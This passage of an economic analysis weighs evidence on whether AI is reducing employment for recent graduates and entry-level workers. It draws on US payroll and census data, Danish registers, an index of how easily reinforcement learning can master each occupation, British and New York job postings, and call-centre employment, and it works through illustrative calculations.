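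The choice of comparison years also matters. Of the four earlier summers, only 2022 came before ChatGPT. If firms have cut junior hiring a little each year since its release, the summers of 2023 to 2025 already contain part of the effect, and 2026 looks normal by comparison. But employers were unusually short of staff in 2022, so that year isn't a neutral baseline either. Fairlie and Wu therefore avoid picking a date when the effect of AI began, and present their results as a description rather than an estimate of what AI caused.

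Using young people without degrees as a comparison group carries a similar risk. In the payroll records, employment also weakened for young workers in exposed occupations with few graduates. If AI is reducing work for both groups, the difference between them understates its effect on graduates.

### The New York Fed's figures

Most news reports on graduate unemployment use a series from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*, which covers people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. Their unemployment rate rose from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026. It fell to 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in more than a year, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), a local news report on the latest update. The rate is lower than Fairlie and Wu's 7.3% mainly because the group is older and the bank adjusts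 for the summer peak.

Underemployment, the share of employed graduates whose occupation doesn't usually require a degree, has moved the other way. It was 41.5% in the first quarter (Quartz, 2026) and 42.5% in the third. The bank cautions that such jobs aren't necessarily badly paid or unskilled, and that some graduates use them as a step towards other work.

Economists disagree about the cause of the longer rise. In NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the ADP study, calls AI "part of the story". David Deming of Harvard thinks remote work is a better explanation, partly because junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. Torsten Slok of Apollo also dates the gap between young graduates and everyone else to around April 2022, according to Fortune (2026).

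Research at the New York Fed supports Deming. In occupations that people can do remotely, such as software engineering, young workers' unemployment rose by nearly a percentage point, while older workers' fell. The researchers estimate that remote work could account for 64% of the increase in young graduates' unemployment, according to Fox 4 News' *Blame this, not AI, for rising unemployment among young college graduates*. Fairlie and Wu's result on remote occupations is consistent with this, but both use CPS data, so they aren't fully independent.

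The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) gives two more reasons to doubt that AI is responsible. About 85% of young graduates work in occupations that have grown strongly in recent years, and unemployment has also risen for young people without degrees. The growth figure is weak evidence about beginners, because in the ADP records total employment in the most exposed occupations also grew while young people's employment there fell. The rise in unemployment among non-graduates fits a general fall in hiring better than it fits a technology that mainly replaces graduate work.

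The New York Fed series can't settle the argument because, as *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, it doesn't separate graduates by exposure to AI. A rise could come entirely from graduates in unexposed fields. The recent fall to 5.2% doesn't show that AI has stopped affecting anyone either, since employers' hiring plans for the class of 2026 had improved. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) lists a planned cut of 2.4% in autumn and a median planned increase of 5.6% the following spring.

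Changes in who belongs to each group also complicate comparisons between graduates and other workers. Money found that recent graduates had lower unemployment than the workforce as a whole from 1996 until 2018, and have usually had higher unemployment since. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, replies that today's graduates are a different group from those of 20 years ago because far more people now have degrees. InContext's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?* rebuilt the New York Fed's charts from CPS records and attributes much of the trend to young non-graduates leaving the labour force. Non-graduates who stop looking for work are no longer counted as unemployed, which makes graduates look worse by comparison even if their own unemployment rate hasn't changed.

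### Fewer exposed jobs, nearly the same unemployment

Suppose 1,000 recent graduates are in the labour force, and employers in exposed occupations hire 50 fewer of them than they otherwise would. Thirty of the 50 take other jobs, 15 go back to university and five keep looking for work.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Working in exposed occupations | 500 | 450 |
| Working in other occupations | 430 | 460 |
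| Unemployed | 70 | 75 |
| Back in education | 0 | 15 |
| Unemployment rate | 7.0% | 7.6% |

Employment falls by 10% in the exposed occupations and grows by 7% in the others. By Brynjolfsson and colleagues' method, the gap is 1 − 0.90/1.07, or about 16%. The unemployment rate rises by 0.6 percentage points, well within the margin of error estimated above. Total employment falls by 2.2%, close to the 1.9% fall for young people in the ADP records.

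Fairlie and Wu's expanded measure also understates the damage when people go back to university. It covers only people who have left education, so it excludes the 15 new students whether or not they would rather be working.

The 30 who changed occupation might appear in the underemployment figures. If 42% of the employed graduates were initially in jobs that didn't require a degree, and all 30 took such jobs, underemployment would rise to about 46%. It would rise less if some became teachers or nurses instead. The one-point rise during 2026 is in the expected direction, but it is small and covers only two quarters of a change that began in 2022.

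The 10% fall matters more than the 0.6 points for the argument about junior knowledge work, because graduates who end up in other occupations aren't learning to do that work. The 0.6 points matter more for judging Amodei's forecast of mass unemployment, and Fairlie and Wu's figures are the more relevant evidence on that question.

AI can also have a small effect on national unemployment and a noticeable one on beginners. CBS News (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI has added 0.1 percentage points to the US unemployment rate. In a labour force of about 170 million, that is about 170,000 people. If a quarter of them belonged to a group of four million recent graduates, that group's unemployment rate would rise by about one percentage point.

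### Census records by industry and by degree subject

The ADP sample overrepresents large employers, whereas statisticians weight CPS respondents so that the sample matches the population. The two sources can therefore differ even when they measure the same thing. For example, if large firms employ half of all young workers but 80% of those in the sample, and they cut young staff by 10% while small firms add 5%, the sample shows a fall of 7% when the true fall is 2.5%.

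Lee Tucker, an economist at the US Census Bureau, avoids most of this problem in *You're (not) Hired* (2026). He uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which come from employers' unemployment insurance reports and cover nearly all private-sector jobs. The data record industry but not occupation, so he ranks detailed industries by exposure. Early-career employment and hiring weakened in the more exposed industries, and young workers' earnings there grew slightly more slowly. A handful of sectors dominate the most exposed fifth of industries, but Tucker found the same link between exposure and hiring across most of the economy. The payroll pattern is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to ADP's clients.

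Tucker also used a triple difference, which subtracts the change among older workers:

$$(\Delta_{\text{young, exposed}} - \Delta_{\text{young, other}}) - (\Delta_{\text{older, exposed}} - \Delta_{\text{older, other}})$$

Suppose young employment falls by 6% in exposed industries and rises by 2% elsewhere, a gap of −8 points, while older employment rises by 1% in exposed industries and 2% elsewhere, a gap of −1 point. Subtracting the older gap from the young one gives −7 points and removes anything that affects exposed industries at all ages. The results suggest that trends in young people's employment, hiring and separations had already begun to shift around the start of the pandemic. Tucker discusses possible reasons, including remote work and rising education levels.

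His simpler comparisons show hiring dropping immediately after ChatGPT's release, which is suspiciously soon if AI was the cause. Employ America, a policy research group, notes that only 3.7% of firms told the Census Bureau they were using AI in September 2023, ten months after the release. Firms may have held back on hiring because they anticipated AI's effects, as Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest for the adopters in their study. If they didn't, something else caused at least the first part of the drop.

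Jobless graduates have no occupation, so Tucker's other study, *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), sorts people by what they studied. It scores each subject by averaging the exposure scores of the occupations that its recent graduates entered before generative AI spread. This measure includes graduates who never find a job, and students chose their subjects before they knew what AI would do to the market.

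The Census Bureau's summary of *Graduating into Disruption* reports that, for graduates in the most exposed subjects, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. The fall in earnings is consistent with graduates taking other jobs, as 30 of them do in the example above.

The size of this effect is compatible with Fairlie and Wu's result, although the two seem to conflict. If the most exposed subjects account for a fifth of graduates, and everyone who missed out on a job kept searching, a 5-point fall in the employment rate in those subjects would raise the unemployment rate of all graduates by about one point. A rise that small would usually be too small to detect in the CPS, and it would be smaller if some of those without jobs went back to university.

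The analysis by subject is the strongest evidence from these sources that graduates in exposed fields are struggling. It is less clear that AI is the cause. In *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, Phil Hill (2026), an education analyst, says the analysis strengthens the case for AI's role but leaves the correction in technology hiring as another explanation. Many people who studied computing graduated just as technology firms stopped expanding, and they would have struggled even without AI.

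### The mix of occupations

If AI were changing the labour market on a large scale, people would be moving between occupations faster than usual. The Yale Budget Lab tracks this with a dissimilarity index,

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |s_{i,t} - s_{i,0}|$$

where $s_{i,t}$ is the share of workers in occupation $i$ at time $t$ and $s_{i,0}$ is its share at the start. The index gives the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the original mix. In a report of October 2025, *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, Gimbel and her colleagues found that the mix had changed only about one percentage point more since ChatGPT's release than over a similar period after the internet began to spread. Part of the change had started before ChatGPT. "We're just not seeing it show up anywhere in the data," Gimbel said in *The job market for young people is brutal. Is AI to blame?*

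The index detects large-scale disruption well but changes in junior hiring poorly. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 are 8% of all workers and half of them have exposed jobs. If a tenth of those jobs disappear and the young people who held them take other work, only 0.4% of all workers have changed occupation. The index moves by at most 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from the ordinary movement of workers between jobs.

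Researchers at the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation in Washington, used five measures of AI exposure in *All Quiet on the AI Front*, and looked at job changes and departures from the labour force as well as employment. They found no clear signs of disruption. Agreement among the five measures makes it less likely that a badly chosen exposure score hid an effect, but the study could still have missed an effect on a group too small to change the total. In a July 2026 policy brief published by SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal suggest that AI could be creating pockets of disruption that national data don't readily reveal. They say there is some evidence of weaker demand for young white-collar workers.

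### Danish registers and firms that buy AI

None of these US sources records whether a particular worker uses AI, but a Danish study does. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago and Emilie Vestergaard of the University of Copenhagen surveyed about 25,000 workers in late 2023 and 2024. The workers were in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and customer support staff. Humlum and Vestergaard then linked the answers to government registers of each person's employer, pay and hours, which are far more accurate than what people remember in an interview.

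Humlum and Vestergaard compared similar workers who had different access to chatbots because some employers encouraged their use and others didn't. Chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and the margins of error ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time, but very little of that saving was passed on as higher pay. These estimates are much more precise than any the CPS can provide for recent graduates.

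The surveys measure the effect of chatbots on the people using them. People who already have a job can keep their pay and hours while their employer stops recruiting, as the US payroll records show. The surveys also ended before agents could do long office tasks, so they provide little evidence about whether a firm with today's agents needs trainees.

Humlum told NPR in August 2026 that if AI were replacing entry-level jobs, the companies using it most should be hiring fewer people. He cited a study of more than 21,000 US firms by Revelio Labs and the financial software company Ramp. At the firms that invested most in AI, the number of entry-level staff grew by 12% in the two years after adoption.

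That result does not fit the expectation that AI will eliminate most junior jobs straight away. But successful firms tend to hire more people and buy more software, so their growth may have little to do with AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger also used Revelio data, but identified adopters by job advertisements instead of spending, and found that junior employment fell at adopters relative to other firms. To choose between the two results, researchers would need to compare firms that were growing equally fast before they bought AI, and check whether the heavy buyers then hired fewer junior workers per experienced hire.

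## Job advertisements and single occupations

If reinforcement learning (RL) is starting to replace junior work, the first signs should appear in occupations that are easy to train a model for, and in job advertisements before employment. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink looked for these signs by combining their index of how easily AI could learn each US occupation with monthly counts of job openings. Other researchers have counted advertisements in Britain and New York, or followed a single occupation, call-centre work, across many countries.

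### One task through the formula

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink give a score of zero to the 40.7% of tasks that need a human body. A language model rates the others from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions. In the table, the scores for matching invoices to purchase orders are invented for illustration. The last column gives the actual averages for all the tasks the model rated.

| Dimension | What earns a high score | Matching invoices | Average task |
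|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result | 9 | 4.5 |
| Simulability | A digital copy of the setting is cheap | 8 | 5.4 |
| Observability | All the relevant information is in digital form | 7 | 5.5 |
| Variability | One instance is much like the next | 5 | 3.7 |
| Decision depth | Few choices depend on earlier ones | 6 | 4.4 |
| Feedback | Signals come often and are specific | 8 | 4.6 |
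| Tool access | Commands do the work, with no screens to click through | 7 | 6.1 |
| Output | The work leaves a product that someone can grade | 9 | 6.4 |

The index rescales the average of the eight scores, $\bar{S}_i$, to run from 0 to 100:

$$RL_i = \frac{\bar{S}_i - 1}{9} \times 100$$

The invoice scores average 7.375, so the task gets about 71. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by O*NET's importance ratings. Suppose a clerk's job consisted of matching invoices (importance 4, score 71), answering suppliers' questions (importance 3, score 50) and filing paper records (importance 2, score 0). The occupation would score (4 × 71 + 3 × 50 + 2 × 0) / 9, or about 48.

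A serious drawback of averaging is that a task can score well while lacking something RL needs. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink write that training is impractical without simulability, yet it counts for only an eighth of the score. A task with 1 for simulability and 9 for everything else would get 78, more than any whole occupation in the index. Using the lowest of the eight scores instead would give a low score to any task that lacks a requirement.

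The paper has two versions with slightly different scores, but clerical jobs score highest in both. In one, data entry keyers score 71.0, correspondence clerks 68.6 and payroll clerks 66.0. Office and administrative support is the highest-scoring broad group, at 49.2, just ahead of computer and mathematical occupations at 47.1.

Across all occupations, the index correlates at 0.88 with the exposure score of Eloundou and colleagues, mostly because physical work scores near zero on both. Among non-physical tasks, the correlation is only 0.15. Musicians and chief executives score high on general exposure but low on this index, because nobody can simulate their work or grade it objectively. Railroad conductors and gas plant operators show the reverse pattern. A conductor's decisions may well be easy to simulate, but railways also employ conductors to be on the train, so a high score doesn't by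 itself imply that the job will disappear.

### Whether beginners come first

In the same version, mid-level positions again score higher than entry-level ones (36.7 versus 33.6), and executive positions score 26.8. These scores fit poorly with the view that RL threatens juniors first because their work is the easiest to learn.

The three-point difference between entry-level and mid-level jobs is small, however, and could come entirely from the mix of occupations. Suppose 35% of entry-level jobs are physical, with an average exposure of 10 points, and the rest are office jobs that average 46.3. The overall entry-level average is then 33.6. If 20% of mid-level jobs are physical, with the same average, and the office jobs average 43.4, the overall mid-level average is 36.7. Entry-level office workers would then be more exposed than mid-level ones, even though entry-level workers as a whole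 are less exposed.

A regression in the paper weakly supports this. Among occupations with similar pay, scores peak where the average worker is at about level 2.8 on a seven-step scale from entry level to executive. When the comparison is limited to occupations in the same broad group, the estimated peak is about 2.4. Both are well below the middle of the scale, so the most trainable occupations are fairly junior but not the most junior.

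Even if RL affected work at every level equally, firms that adjusted by hiring less would produce an age gap like the one Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. The index therefore undermines one reason for expecting juniors to be hit first, but it does not show that the expectation is wrong.

### The job-openings test

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink used job advertisements collected by Revelio Labs for 867 occupations, up to November 2025. Their difference-in-differences analysis compares occupations within the same broad group, such as payroll clerks and receptionists, so a general slump in office hiring doesn't affect the result. After ChatGPT's release, an occupation that scored one standard deviation higher (about 15 points) had 2.9% fewer openings than it otherwise would have had.

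The p-value is 0.085, so an estimate at least this far from zero would turn up about one time in twelve if there were no effect. The standard error is 1.7 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 6% to a rise of 0.4%.

ChatGPT's release is also an odd starting date for measuring an effect of RL on checkable tasks, since the first reasoning model appeared almost two years later. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink estimated the difference month by month, openings in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations moved together until late 2024, when openings in the high-scoring ones began to slow. If nothing happened before November 2024, the average fall of 2.9% over 37 months would have come from an average fall of about 8% over the last 13. That would be a substantial effect, and the timing fits RL better than it fits interest rates or the end of the pandemic.

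The data cover only a year, and the researchers call the slowdown suggestive. The regression does not control for general exposure to AI, which is closely related to the index, so the slowdown could reflect chatbots of any kind. It also counts all openings together, so a fall in advertisements for experienced payroll managers would count as much as a fall in those for trainees. The test therefore provides little evidence about beginners, even if the effect is real.

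### Scores from a language model

The index's main ratings come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was instructed to write a justification before each score and to consider methods that might plausibly exist within five years. The ratings are therefore partly one model's forecast of AI research. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink checked them against known cases of deployment but left validation by human experts for later work.

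*Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of model can matter for a different index, which measures how far generative AI could speed up a job. Nine language models were given the same tasks and instructions, but the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% with one model to 38% with another. Rankings were far more stable, with correlations between pairs of models from 0.74 to 0.92. Running the same model again hardly changed the ranking, but moving to a new version from the same company changed it as much as switching companies did.

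This suggests that the order of occupations in the RL index is more reliable than the scores. Payroll clerks probably do rank above chief executives, but another rater might reverse a three-point difference between seniority levels. Agreement among models doesn't rule out error, because their ratings could all reflect the same misconception about what payroll clerks do.

Henseke and colleagues also tested the use of such scores to study vacancies. With all nine sets of ratings, new British job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations after 2022, although the series was already trending before then. They then allowed occupations that people can do from home to follow a separate path over time. With this change, seven of the nine sets showed a significant rise in advertisements for exposed occupations, two showed a small fall, and the combined estimate was indistinguishable from zero.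 The job-openings test for the RL index does not adjust for remote work, though comparing occupations within broad groups reduces the problem.

### British firms

Klein Teeselink had earlier studied Britain using general exposure scores. He gave each firm the average score of its employees' occupations, then used millions of job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025 to compare more and less exposed firms before and after ChatGPT's release. Vickers, in *Is The UK Jobs Market Ready For AI's 'Transitionary Shocks'?*, reports that highly exposed firms reduced total employment by 4.5% on average and junior positions by 5.8%. They also became 16.3 percentage points less likely to post new vacancies. Advertisements for software engineers and data analysts fell most, while those for customer-facing jobs such as sales representatives rose slightly.

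Vickers adds that the reduction was almost entirely in junior positions. For a 5.8% cut in junior jobs to account for the whole 4.5% cut in employment, juniors would have to make up 78% of the staff, which would imply a broad definition of "junior". The figures probably come from separate estimates and needn't add up exactly, but the study is better evidence about staff below management than about people in their first job.

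In Singh's interview, *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (2026), Klein Teeselink says the effects were concentrated in high-wage industries and occupations. In low-wage ones, exposed and unexposed firms continued to behave alike. He also says the groups had followed similar paths before ChatGPT, whereas Henseke and colleagues found that exposed occupations were already losing ground. Klein Teeselink's data are organised by firm, and Henseke and colleagues' by occupation and district. Only Henseke and colleagues' vacancy estimates are known to disappear after an adjustment for remote work. Until someone makes the same adjustment in the firm data, it is hard to know how much of the 5.8% is due to AI.

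Klein Teeselink himself doubts that the result shows automation. He told Singh that "this could all just reflect uncertainty", with firms holding back because they don't know whether they will need people in a few years. A later study he wrote with Daniel Carey offers some support for this explanation. It covers hundreds of millions of advertisements in 39 countries and finds a 6.1% average decline in occupations with many exposed tasks, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). The declines were larger in countries with stricter employment protection. Caution would produce that pattern, because a mistaken hire costs more where dismissal is difficult, but it isn't obvious that automation alone would.

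The same study distinguishes jobs by which of their tasks AI can do. When AI takes over the routine parts, the remaining work is more specialised, fewer people can do it, and pay rises. A human resources specialist who no longer does the paperwork spends the day on difficult disputes between employees. This is good for the specialist, but a school-leaver who could have done the paperwork can't yet handle the disputes.

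More recent British figures are consistent with a shift towards experienced staff. Fortune (2026) reported in August that firms were posting about 10% fewer vacancies than in January 2025, according to the job site Indeed, while creating jobs for experienced people with AI skills. These figures are raw totals with no comparison group.

### Entry-level advertisements in New York

*Strengthening NYC's Entry-Level Tech Pathways in the Age of AI* (Center for Urban Future, 2026) reports the largest recent fall in junior advertisements, a 49% drop in entry-level postings for technology jobs in New York City since 2022. Across all fields, entry-level postings fell by 29% in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 21% in those with minimal exposure. By the measure Brynjolfsson and colleagues use for their payroll gap, postings in the most exposed occupations are 41% lower than if they had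 kept pace with those in the least exposed.

That is about twice the payroll gap, which is to be expected because advertisements measure new openings, while payrolls measure everyone already in a job, and total employment changes slowly even when recruitment halves. Relabelling can also exaggerate the fall. If a firm rewrites a beginner's post to ask for two years' experience, the entry-level advertisement disappears but the job remains. Training organisations told the Center for an Urban Future that their graduates now compete with laid-off workers who have two or three years' experience, which gives firms a reason to raise their requirements.

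The starting point also matters, because the pandemic boom in technology hiring lasted into 2022. The center names higher capital costs and economic uncertainty as further causes. But Davis (2026) reports in *New York City’s Tech Labor Market Has Surpassed San Francisco* that New York's technology workforce grew by 8.4% between 2022 and 2025, so a shrinking industry did not cause the fall in junior postings. Employers seem to have grown in other ways, such as by hiring experienced people. Entry-level postings in which employers ask for AI skills rose by 20%, though the center doesn't suggest that these have replaced the lost postings.

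Showing that firms have turned against beginners in particular also requires knowing what happened to advertisements for senior staff. The center describes demand for senior people with technical skills as strong. But *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarises Iscenko and Curto Millet's finding that, nationally, junior and senior postings in highly exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. If that holds, much of the drop in junior advertisements is part of a general decline in hiring for these occupations.

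### Call centres

Customer support is a good occupation to examine for an effect of RL. Many calls end in something a program can check, such as a refund or a changed address, and developers already have simulated support desks, including Surge AI's computer shop. Call centres also hire many people with no office experience.

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) puts worldwide call center employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after not falling in any of the previous 62. The latest fall is the steepest. The decline began in high-income countries.

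Revelio Labs also compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. The two grew together until ChatGPT's release, after which call centres stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing. A general downturn is therefore an unlikely explanation, but causes specific to call centres, such as customers moving to websites and apps, remain possible.

In the Philippines, however, where call centres are a major employer, the industry's own figures show job growth. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), by the economist J.C. Punongbayan in The Straits Times, cites the industry association's report that contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of 3.7% to 1.68 million.

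The two figures are consistent because call-centre employment can grow in one country while the world total falls. As a hypothetical example, ten million call-centre workers at the peak could be split into four million in rich countries, 1.6 million in the Philippines and 4.4 million elsewhere. If rich countries then cut 480,000 jobs, the Philippines added 60,000 and the rest lost 110,000, the total would fall by 5.3%. Firms may be automating some calls while moving those that still need a person to cheaper countries. The operator TP, for example, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and cost cutting, according to Revelio Labs, and in October it opened its 29th Philippine site, with more than 1,000 jobs (Macayan, 2026, *TP opens 29th Philippine site in Pasay, adding 1,000+ jobs*).

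Relocation can't be the whole explanation, because Revelio Labs also found call centres stalling or declining in middle-income countries. The sources may differ partly because they count different jobs. The Philippine figure includes business process work such as handling accounts or medical records for foreign clients. If a million of those workers answered calls and their number fell by 2%, 13% growth in the other 620,000 jobs would still leave the segment with 60,000 more workers. Revelio Labs builds its data from public professional profiles, which many call-centre workers may not have and others may not update promptly. An industry association also has an interest in publishing encouraging numbers.

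The association's increase also covers only 2025, while Revelio's data continue into 2026, when the global decline was speeding up. Philippine employment could have started falling after 2025.

AI may also be creating some of the work. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant helped support staff resolve 15% more customer problems per hour, with the largest gains among the least experienced. At that rate, a centre with a fixed number of problems needs 13% fewer people. To increase its staff by 3.7% instead, it would have to take on about 19% more problems. Cheaper service could attract some of that demand, and economists who spoke to Fortune (2026) suggested that AI translation makes it easier to sell labour across borders. Other countries have not had the same success. Sharma (2026) reports in *QA* that Jamaica's industry is trying to win back 10,000 outsourcing jobs.

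Growth of 60,000 also doesn't rule out that AI has replaced some workers, because hiring might have been faster without AI. The Philippine industry had aimed for 2.5 million workers by 2028 but has lowered its best case to 2.14 million. The Straits Times points out that the original target needed growth of about 9.6% a year, so it may simply have been too ambitious. Proposed US laws against moving call centres abroad could also discourage clients.

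Losing this route into office work would hurt beginners. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8% of people who move on from call-centre work in middle-income countries reach technical support, customer success or software and data jobs, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. The Philippine total doesn't show whether beginners there can still enter office work this way. The AI assistant helps inexperienced staff, which gives firms a reason to keep hiring them, but the simplest calls, on which recruits used to learn, are also the easiest to automate. The association could settle the question by publishing how many of its members' 2025 hires had never worked in an office before.
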